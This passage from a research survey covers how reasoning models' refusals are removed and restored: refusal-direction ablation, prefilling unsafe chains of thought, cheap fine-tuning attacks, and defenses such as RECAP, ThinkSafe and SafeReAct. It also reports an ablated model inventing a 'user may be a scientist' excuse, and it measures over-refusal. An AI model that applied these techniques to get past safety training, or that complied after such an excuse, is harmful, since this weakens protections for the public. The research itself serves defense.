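where *x* is the activations and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. In two dimensions, if *x* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part of the activations along the refusal direction disappears and the rest stays the same.

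The researchers made one version of the direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores after removing the direction, on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused.

| Model | Direction from the prompt | Direction from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
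| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Removing either direction made every model more compliant, but the effect was uneven. In the distilled Llama model, removing the direction taken from the chain of thought worked about three times as well as removing the other. The two directions were quite different in most cases, so removing only one may leave part of the refusal signal in place.

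Some low scores reflect unfinished chains of thought rather than refusals. When the researchers removed the direction taken from the prompt, 40% of gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought never finished, and they scored these as 0. The answers it completed were highly compliant. Qwen3-8B finished nearly all its chains, so more of its low scores must come from refusals or weak answers.

The removal changed the models' reasoning as well as their answers. When asked about equipping an illegal drug laboratory, gpt-oss-20b normally cited its policy and refused. After the removal, it suggested that the user might be a scientist, an excuse much like those in self-jailbreaking, and then answered.

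It also made the models worse at reasoning. On tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, most scores fell by 5% to 30% of their original values. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than in chat models.

That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a comparison with earlier work on chat models rather than a matched test. Reasoning benchmarks may also be more sensitive to this kind of edit, because it slightly disturbs every token and a long chain of thought gives those disturbances more chances to cause a mistake.

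### Refusal after three kinds of safety training

The type of safety training may also affect how easily refusal separates from ability. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, training that added reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts, both including jailbreaks, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

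| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
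| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and made them safer on StrongREJECT, but it helped much less on WildJailbreak, where preference training gave the best protection. The preference-trained models were trained on fewer prompts than the others (11,179 compared with 20,000), so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

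Training with reasoning also changed how the models represent refusal internally, compared with supervised and preference training. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal grew gradually across the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked and then declined after the other two methods.

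The researchers then looked for each model's refusal circuit, the set of components that produce its refusals. They used activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one prompt to another and measures how the model's tendency to refuse changes. After training with reasoning, the Llama model's refusals depended heavily on one component near its final layer, with a normalized effect of 0.90, even though its refusal signal builds gradually across layers. After supervised fine-tuning, the attention head with the largest effect suppressed refusal, with a value of −0.33.

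Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering could adjust refusal without damaging other abilities by giving the steered models 200 general knowledge questions. Moderate steering lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 35.5% to 16.5% after supervised fine-tuning, from 28.5% to 11.5% after preference training, and from 31.5% to 24.5% after training with reasoning. Stronger steering reduced all three to between 0% and 4%. Steering hardly changed Gemma's accuracy with any training method. Whether steering can change refusal without reducing accuracy therefore depends at least as much on the model as on whether its safety training used reasoning.

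Nguyen and colleagues describe a "trilemma" in which no method spread refusal across many components, kept it separate from ability and allowed precise corrections all at once. They found this pattern in nine trained models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and it may not hold for other methods or larger models. The reasoning examples came from GPT-4o and were used only for safety training, so these models may differ from ones that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

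The link between refusal and reasoning ability gives a reasoning model some protection against an attacker who edits its activations, because the edits may also weaken its reasoning. It gives much less protection against further training, as OpenAI's reinforcement learning test on gpt-oss-120b showed. Even if refusal and reasoning share components, an attacker who can train the weights doesn't need to find a single direction that separates them.

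## Changing behavior by writing part of the model's reasoning

Prefilling works because a language model computes its next token in the same way whoever wrote the text before it. Call the user's request *u*, the opening of the chain of thought *c*₁ and the rest of it *c*₂. The model draws *c*₂ and the answer *a* from

p(*c*₂, *a* | *u*, *c*₁; θ).

The model normally writes the start of its reasoning, *c*₁, but in prefilling someone else writes it. A model that would have begun by noting that a request is illegal may instead continue from a half-written plan for answering it. The first sentence of a chain of thought sometimes determines whether a model refuses, so even a short prefill can change its response.

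### Who can supply the text

Anyone running an open-weight model can prefill its reasoning, but hosted services differ in what they allow. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) compared four companies' services. One company let customers edit the reasoning itself, while OpenAI ignored any text customers wrote in the model's turn.

Anthropic has become stricter over time about letting customers write part of Claude's output. In 2025 it explained in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* how customers could write the opening of an answer, for example to get a particular format. But it didn't allow this with extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode.

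Claude's reasoning now reaches customers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with their next message. The encryption should stop customers from passing off their own text as Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service for its newest models also checks whether anything before a block has changed. If something has, the service returns an error or, if the customer prefers, drops the block. Anthropic added this check to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it.

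Third parties might get text into the reasoning too. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that some models search the web or run code while thinking, which could expose them to harmful text from outside.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

The clearest experiment on prefilled reasoning is in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025). In it, models had to continue from the first 200 words of another model's chain of thought. One set of openings came from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B, the least safe model tested, and another came from the distilled Qwen 32B, the safest of the DeepSeek distilled models tested.

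The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT prompts that got a safe final answer, according to GPT-4o. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from Qwen 1.5B | Opening from Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
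| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

The paper reports that the unsafe openings lowered the scores of the other four DeepSeek students by 36.4% on average, and that the safer openings raised scores by 91.7%. Both figures are averages of relative changes. The 32B model, for example, lost 37.06 points, or 51.3% of its original score, and the other three lost 42.2%, 22.1% and 29.8% of theirs. The average loss was about 21 percentage points.

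The weakest model makes the average percentage gain look much larger, because its score rose 265%, from 14.01 to 51.12. The other three gained 76.9%, 23.2% and 2.3%, an average of 34%. The average gain across all four was about 20 points, so the safer text raised scores about as much as the unsafe text lowered them.

The 1.5B and 32B models scored about the same as before when they continued from their own openings. These two controls show that inserting text didn't do much by itself. In all ten cases where a model continued from another model's text, its score fell between the two models' original scores.

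Qwen3-4B became less safe even with the "safer" text because the 32B model that wrote it, though safer than DeepSeek's other distilled models, is much less safe than Qwen3-4B. The 32B model's reasoning also raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Qwen3-4B answered, from 84.0% to 93.2%. The borrowed text seems to have made Qwen3-4B more willing to comply in general.

Two hundred words may be more than the opening of a chain of thought, though. After safety training, the 14B Qwen model's chains of thought on these prompts averaged 222 tokens, or about 170 words. If the original models' chains were that short, the supplied text often also included the conclusion.

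Models also follow supplied reasoning on subjects unrelated to safety. On 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued from the 32B model's reasoning. The 32B model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued from the 1.5B model's reasoning.

A model that can recognize bad reasoning may still fail to recover from it. Yang and colleagues found that distilled R1 models could usually tell when a piece of reasoning addressed the wrong question. But when the researchers inserted the same text into the models' own chains of thought, the models tended to continue from it and got many more answers wrong. Adding a cue to think again helped with some kinds of bad reasoning, but never restored accuracy to its original level.

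In three model families, larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short pieces of irrelevant reasoning. The smallest model in each family also gave the fewest harmful answers when researchers tried to elicit them with irrelevant text. Peng and colleagues' 32B model fits this pattern, since it lost the most points with the unsafe openings.

### Training a model to recover

Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice at recovering from bad reasoning, because it rewards good final answers without deliberately starting the model from it. Their method, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), adds such starts to training.

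The researchers first collect openings for a model's reasoning that lead toward the wrong response. For harmful prompts, they take unsafe reasoning from a model with little safety training. For harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they take reasoning that leads toward a refusal, written by a model they have made overcautious. They keep up to 500 words of each.

In training, only half of these prompts come with a bad opening. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and graders score only the final answers. Responses that follow a bad opening score badly, so the model has to depart from the opening to earn the reward.

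The training method is a variant of GRPO. Leaving out the limits on the size of each update, it increases

Σ *A*ᵢ log p(*o*ᵢ,ₜ | *x*, *o*ᵢ,₍<ₜ₎), summed over all responses *i* and positions *t* > ℓ,

where *x* is the prompt, *o*ᵢ,ₜ is the token at position *t* of response *i*, *A*ᵢ is that response's advantage and ℓ is the length of the opening. The sum skips the opening, which is the same in all 16 responses and wasn't the model's choice. The model learns only from how it continued.

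This method uses the same mechanism as the attacks that reward compliance, but its grader rewards safe and helpful answers. The researchers applied it to two distilled models, using 2,000 safety and over-refusal prompts and 3,000 mathematics problems. They never supplied a bad opening for the mathematics problems. They also trained each model on the same prompts by ordinary reinforcement learning, without supplying any openings.

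Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning and after RECAP. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 57.8 → 96.8 → 99.7 | 68.7 → 99.0 → 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT with unsafe openings | 45.1 → 79.2 → 98.7 | 49.2 → 80.5 → 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.4 → 72.9 → 88.8 | 34.4 → 77.6 → 91.7 |
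| Fortress jailbreaks, safe answers | 60.8 → 68.9 → 86.8 | 57.9 → 67.9 → 80.2 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 90.4 → 78.0 → 91.9 | 96.0 → 96.8 → 96.8 |
| Fortress, harmless prompts answered | 90.0 → 82.8 → 91.8 | 95.0 → 95.0 → 97.6 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 81.0 → 82.2 → 83.6 | 86.4 → 88.8 → 90.0 |

RECAP scored on average about 10 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on harmful prompts, 15 points higher on jailbreaks and 6 points higher on harmless prompts. The paper's figures of 12.3%, 21.0% and 7.8% are relative changes. Nearly all of the gain on harmful prompts came from the test with unsafe openings, because ordinary reinforcement learning had already made the models refuse almost every plain harmful request. Most of the gain on harmless prompts came from the Llama model, which ordinary training had made overcautious.

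The improvement on jailbreaks is more surprising, because nobody supplied any reasoning in those tests. Three people who rated 250 responses judged 92.8% safe after RECAP and 82.0% after ordinary training, so the gain doesn't depend on the automated judge. Mathematical ability didn't suffer. Both models scored the same on AIME 2024 after RECAP as they had before any of this training.

The researchers also varied the openings. Training with safe openings made the model less safe than training with none, probably because it could earn the reward just by continuing good text. Supplying bad openings for three-quarters of the harmful prompts worked better than supplying them for every one, since the model then also practiced starting its reasoning by itself.

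### Attacks designed against RECAP

Peng and colleagues tried two attacks meant to prevent this recovery. One replaced the whole chain of thought, so the model wrote only the answer. After RECAP training, the Llama model still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time and the Qwen model 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The other repeatedly told the model to start over and supplied the bad opening again. After three rounds, the RECAP model's score had fallen from 98.7% to 97.4%, and the ordinary model's from 79.2% to 69.7%.

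The researchers attribute RECAP's success to self-reflection, meaning that the model re-examines its reasoning partway through. Some evidence supports this, since 74.2% of the RECAP model's responses on WildJailbreak contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. But the RECAP model still refused nearly every time when its whole chain of thought was replaced, so it could not have reflected there. RECAP must therefore also have made the answer depend less on the reasoning before it.

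Protection against other jailbreaks was weaker. Against five prompt-only attacks that its training hadn't included, the Llama model gave safe answers 78.9% to 88.1% of the time, compared with 16.2% to 30.2% for the original model. An attacker with several attempts would still often succeed.

RECAP's openings also stay fixed while the model changes. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed set covers too few of the mistakes a model makes on its own. During training, their method cuts off the model's own reasoning where it first becomes unsafe and trains the model to recover from that point. They report better recovery than with the other methods they compared, including RECAP.

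### Borrowed reasoning that improves safety

In *Thought Manipulation* (April 2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce computation by having an ordinary chat model briefly outline an approach to each problem, then giving the outline to a reasoning model as a finished chain of thought. They also tested how this affected safety, using more than 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard rated safe. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the other two are DeepSeek's distilled models.

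| Source of the reasoning | QwQ-32B | Distilled Qwen 32B | Distilled Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 66.3 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.4 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 | 60.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 77.9 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 74.0 | 71.5 | 73.5 |
| None (empty reasoning) | 95.6 | 98.2 | 96.0 |

The paper reports an average safety gain of about 10%. That matches the results with Qwen-Plus, but the average over all four writers is only about 4 points. The two small writers made little difference, and one of them made the distilled 32B model less safe.

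Leaving the reasoning empty was much safer than filling it with any borrowed text. Part of the benefit of borrowing may therefore come from displacing the model's own reasoning, which fits Latif and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models are safer with thinking off. But removing the reasoning lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, from 70.0% to 40.0% for QwQ-32B and from 68.9% to 43.3% for the distilled 32B model. The researchers didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests more often.

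A smaller intervention may avoid that drawback. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, which monitors the chain of thought and inserts a short safety reminder only when the reasoning starts to look unsafe. The study tested six open models that handle both images and text. For one of them, the success rate of a set of jailbreaks fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test hardly changed (65.2% before and 65.0% after). Intervening during the first one to three steps of reasoning was usually enough.

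### From small distilled models to larger ones

Most of the models in these experiments were distilled from DeepSeek models, which may make them unusually easy to redirect. Liu and colleagues found that when they supplied a finished chain of thought for a mathematics problem, the distilled models almost always went straight to the answer. QwQ-32B often resumed reasoning, especially on harder problems, which gives a model another chance to detect that something is wrong.

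In September 2026, Brůna and colleagues reported that supplying harmful reasoning alone had almost no effect on three recent models from Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. This is good evidence against assuming that the large effects in small distilled models carry over to newer ones. It doesn't show why the results differ, because the newer models are larger and have had more safety training, and the study also used different prompts and supplied text.

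The study also covered only one set of 100 plainly harmful requests, which the models almost never answered to begin with. Two of the providers don't let customers edit the model's reasoning, so the test only approximated this for their models. Two of the three models were vulnerable to other forms of supplied text, so the finding doesn't mean that providers can safely let customers write in the model's turn.

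Some newer models resist text that someone else wrote for them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to choose between harmless options, such as two kinds of video game, and supplied reasoning in favor of the option each model normally rejected. Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the supplied position 48.6% of the time. When the researchers asked whether someone else had written part of its text, it correctly said yes in about 35% of cases and never said so about text it had written itself.

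Whether a model resisted the text was almost unrelated to whether it noticed that the text was foreign (a correlation of 0.08). Models resisted far more often when the text contradicted their usual choice than when the text supported it. A firm existing preference therefore seems to matter more than detecting the interference. If the same is true of refusals, thorough safety training could protect a model from supplied reasoning even if the model never notices it. That would help explain the result from September 2026, but this protection may not be reliable, because Qwen3-4B initially gave safe answers to 95% of harmful requests and still lost almost 19 points.

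### Comparison with fine-tuning

Prefilling needs less access than fine-tuning, because it requires only a way to place text in the model's turn. A provider can block prefilling for all users at once by rejecting such text. With open weights, no provider can block it, but anyone who can prefill an open model can also fine-tune it.

Prefilling affects only one response, so the attacker has to supply new text for every request. Fine-tuning changes every later response, and the attacker can share the altered model with others, who need no skill to use it.

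Prefilling is also cheaper than fine-tuning because it takes a few hundred words from another model and no training, but the saving is small. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for under $0.20, and reinforcement learning on small open models took less than two GPU hours. Defending against prefilling costs more. RECAP used 32 data-center GPUs for the 8B model and 64 for the 14B model, though a developer pays for this only once.

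For someone who has the weights, fine-tuning is usually the stronger method. Unsafe openings lowered the distilled Llama 8B model's share of safe answers from 57.8% to 45.1%. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a few hundred harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The tests differ, but not enough to explain the gap. RECAP may not help against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, since Peng and colleagues tested it against supplied reasoning and jailbreaks but not further training.

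## Restoring refusal with small amounts of training

Fine-tuning can also push a model back toward refusing harmful requests. Yong and Bach achieved this by mixing only 50 safety examples into the data that taught the model to reason. Most other methods train a finished reasoning model on about 1,000 more examples, which takes less than an hour on a few GPUs. Researchers disagree about how much this safety training reduces reasoning ability, and it may also make models refuse more harmless requests.

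### The safety tax

The strongest evidence that this training has a downside comes from *Safety Tax*, a March 2025 paper by Huang, Hu and colleagues. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an ordinary Qwen chat model, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In one version, called DirectRefusal, every response was the same one-sentence thought followed by a refusal. The other version used examples with long chains of thought from SafeChain, an existing safety dataset.

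The table shows harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts and average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs and removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 8 points and did not improve safety.

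Accuracy scores don't distinguish lost ability from unwillingness, because refusing a harmless problem counts as a wrong answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed that models fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal often refused ordinary coding problems. The dataset contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't teach a model when to answer. Some of the drop in accuracy, or "tax", is probably over-refusal.

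### Why a smaller update may be enough

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 14B Qwen models on the same plain refusals but used LoRA. The best LoRA versions of the 7B model beat the original on every reasoning and coding test and scored only about 3 points lower on safety than the fully fine-tuned model. The 14B model lost a little accuracy and became about as safe as with full fine-tuning. They compared checkpoints from ten rounds of training, so picking the best ones somewhat overstates LoRA's performance.

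How much a LoRA update can change depends on its rank, the number of columns in the first of its two small matrices. With a rank of 1, the update can respond to only one pattern in its input and push the output in only one direction. A rank-1 update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 trained numbers.

Such a small change could be enough because refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Full fine-tuning has no such limit. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how widely it spread its changes using the stable rank,

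stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²,

where the σᵢ are the strengths of the separate directions in which an update acts, and σ₁ is the largest. An update that acts in one direction has a stable rank of 1, and one that acts equally in ten directions has a stable rank of 10. For the fully fine-tuned 14B model, the figure was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. The researchers argue that many of these changes do nothing for safety and interfere with reasoning.

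Their tests mostly support this. A rank of 1 gave the best results, and reasoning generally declined as the rank rose. Changing only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked almost as well as changing them all. They also suspected that LoRA does less damage because its updates overlap less with the original weights, but reducing the overlap further brought only small and inconsistent gains.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always cause large losses, so rank can't be the whole explanation. The learning rate also matters. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) found that a 7B model's reasoning declined markedly at the rate Huang and colleagues had used, but stayed close to its original level at a tenth of that rate.

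### Examples built from written policies

*STAR-1* updated every weight with a lower learning rate and better examples, and its models lost little reasoning ability. Wang, Tu and colleagues began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They then wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and rules for responding.

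GPT-4o assigned every instruction to one or more of the eight categories. DeepSeek-R1 received each instruction with the matching policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. If asked to write an email that tricks someone into revealing bank details, it would cite the privacy policy's rule and refuse. GPT-4o then scored each response for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three.

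To reach 1,000 while keeping variety, the researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest value of

share of examples from its source × share of examples in its category,

counting only examples whose source and category were both overrepresented.

Training on the result raised the share of safe responses by 40 percentage points on average across five of DeepSeek's distilled models, and lowered reasoning accuracy by 1.1 points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 35.8% safe responses to 90.3%. The 7B model lost the most reasoning accuracy, 3 points, while the 32B model gained 1.3. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

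The written reasoning in the training examples contributed to the gain. When trained on the answers alone, the 1.5B model reached only 54.1% and the 7B model 79.2%, compared with 93.3% for the 7B model trained with the reasoning included. Ordinary chat models, by contrast, became slightly safer without the reasoning. Safety examples thus seem to work best when they match the way a model already responds.

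### How long the reasoning needs to be

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of safety reasoning on four models. They trained each model on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, plus 100 harmless requests.

Simply collecting safe responses from R1 worked poorly. Even after filtering, in about two-thirds of them the model refused the harmful core of a request but considered playing along with the rest, such as a persona the user wanted it to adopt. The researchers call this weak vacillation. In a test on the 7B model, removing four other bad patterns from the data didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

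The researchers then told R1 to refuse harmful requests without looking for another way to fulfill them. They also had GPT-4o either write short reasoning or check the request against a fixed list of eight harms. They measured attack success on plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Reasoning in the safety examples | Attack success | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
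|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 64.8% | 2.0% |
| R1's safe responses | 40.8% | 64.0% | 1.9% |
| R1 told to refuse firmly | 5.7% | 62.7% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 63.7% | 6.9% |
| Fixed checklist | 4.2% | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| Empty reasoning | 31.5% | 56.0% | 4.8% |

The short reasoning was about 40% as long as R1's firm refusals and protected the models about as well. Leaving the reasoning empty was much less reliable. It gave the distilled 7B model no protection on average. It made Qwen3-14B very safe, but that model's score on programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

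A brief check is therefore enough for requests that are clearly harmful once the disguise is removed. The study didn't include requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, where the model would have more to work out by deliberating longer.

### Learning from the model's own refusals

Training on examples written by another model can pull a model away from its usual way of reasoning. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model write its own training examples. Before each harmful request, the method adds a sentence saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and Llama Guard filters out unsafe results. Training then leaves out the added sentence, much as deliberative alignment leaves out the written rules. The model also trains on its own answers to harmless requests, which helps it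 stay useful.

The mathematical argument for this method concerns how far the training examples lie from the model's normal output. Let *p* be the original model's distribution of responses to a prompt, and α the probability that a response passes the safety filter. For any distribution *r* made up only of passing responses,

KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺),

where *p*⁺ is the model's own distribution limited to responses that pass. If a quarter of its responses pass, the first term is 1.39, whatever the source of the examples. The second term is zero only if the examples come from the model's own passing responses. A teacher that writes differently adds to it.

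This result holds exactly for harmless prompts. On harmful ones, the added sentence also changes how the model writes, so the second term is no longer zero. A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its reasoning ability.

The added sentence is necessary in practice. In a version without it, Lee and colleagues kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of passing that test, so most of the data came from requests the model already refused. Training on this data didn't make Qwen3-8B safer.

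With the sentence, Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful answers across three benchmarks fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and its reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. The method helped DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model much less, lowering its rate from 67.0% to 55.9%. That model started without instruction tuning, so it may have had little safety knowledge to use.

### Reinforcement learning for safety

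Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses. In December 2025, *Beyond SFT* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning using the same prompts as STAR-1. A separate reward model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought.

The distilled Qwen 7B model's safety score on AIR-Bench rose from 0.26 before training to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.66 after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 46.3% to 46.9% and then 49.5% over the same stages. Like RECAP, the method improved both safety and mathematics. Qwen3-8B also became safer, though its score on graduate-level science questions fell by about a point.

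The study offers a partial explanation based on entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. The researchers measured it at words such as "wait" and "but", where a chain of thought may change course. Reinforcement learning reduced this entropy from 0.24 to 0.09 on harmful prompts but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on mathematics problems, where supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 2.73. After reinforcement learning, the model seems to have become more decisive about harmful requests while still exploring alternatives in mathematics.

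Reinforcement learning isn't always the better choice. When Lee and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-0.6B model, GRPO took 21.3 hours and their own method took about three. The GRPO model reasoned slightly better (45.7% against 44.0%) but was less safe. Some of the safety gain in *Beyond SFT* could come from a model that refuses more of everything, because AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe and the paper doesn't report over-refusal.

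### Whether reasoning training hides safety or removes it

The success of such small repairs suggests that reasoning training leaves much of a model's safety training intact. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) claims that the original safety mechanism survives but is masked by overactive reasoning. *R1-Act* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to models failing to activate their safety knowledge.

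Li and colleagues first showed that prompts alone can recover some safety. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut the distilled Llama 8B model's rate of harmful answers from 33% to 17% on one benchmark and from 29% to 1% on another. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%.

Their main evidence comes from disabling parts of the model. They scored the importance of each weight for a task as

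importance = |weight| × size of its input,

and removed weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning problems but outside the top 30% for safety examples. Harmful answers became clearly less common in both models tested. Removing a random 20% of the weights made little difference.

SafeReAct builds on this to repair the model. It uses LoRA to make the model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the disabled version, which is also reminded not to produce harmful content. A second objective keeps activations on reasoning problems unchanged. The method needs harmful prompts but no written refusals. Across four reasoning models, harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 23–45% to at most 1%, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only one or two points.

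SafeReAct clearly works, but the evidence that reasoning masks refusals is weaker. Li and colleagues don't report how well the disabled models could still reason or write, and a judge may rate a broken model's output as safe. They also chose how much to remove using JailbreakBench and took their safety examples from AdvBench, the other benchmark in the test. The random removal had neither advantage. A fairer control would use the same procedure to remove weights important for an unrelated skill, such as translation. If that also restored refusals, reasoning wouldn't be what had masked them.

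Another test would be to apply SafeReAct to a model that never had safety training. If it worked equally well there, it would be teaching the model to refuse, since there would be no safety training to reactivate. SafeReAct did work on the distilled Qwen 7B model, which comes close to this case because it also started without instruction tuning. The probes in earlier experiments support only the weaker claim that models can still recognize harm after fine-tuning.

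### Better judgment or more refusals

A repair that improves a model's judgment should reduce harmful answers without making it refuse many harmless requests. Lee and colleagues tested several repairs, all with LoRA, under the same conditions. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

| Training | Llama 8B, harmful answers | Llama 8B, harmless refused | Qwen3-8B, harmful answers | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused |
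|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 26.0% | 0.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 18.1% | 37.6% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 38.9% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 6.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 1.2% |

Llama 8B here is DeepSeek's distilled version. The plain refusals in DirectRefusal mostly taught the models to refuse. This is a serious problem for the LoRA result because Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same data and didn't measure over-refusal. Their updates were smaller and changed different parts of the model, so the rates may not be exactly the same, but good mathematics scores don't rule out over-refusal.

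STAR-1 falls in between, and its results depend heavily on the training method. With full fine-tuning, the distilled Qwen 7B model responded safely to 99% of StrongREJECT prompts, but Zhang and colleagues found that it refused 34% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues found that with LoRA, the model refused only 2.4% of harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 48% of the StrongREJECT prompts. The two methods seem to have moved the model's threshold for refusing by different amounts, even with the same examples.

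Adding harmless requests to the training data reduces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. STAR-1 added up to 915 that resembled the harmful ones, which reduced over-refusal from about 31% to 22% in two models. The share of safe responses also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out their 100 harmless examples raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7%. Those examples came from XSTest, the benchmark they also used to measure over-refusal, so the lower rates with the examples included may partly reflect training on similar prompts.

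ThinkSafe's results on Qwen3-8B are the best evidence of improved judgment, because harmful answers fell by more than three-quarters while refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose. Models trained with SafeReAct also did well, refusing at most about 4% of harmless prompts, as measured by a keyword search.

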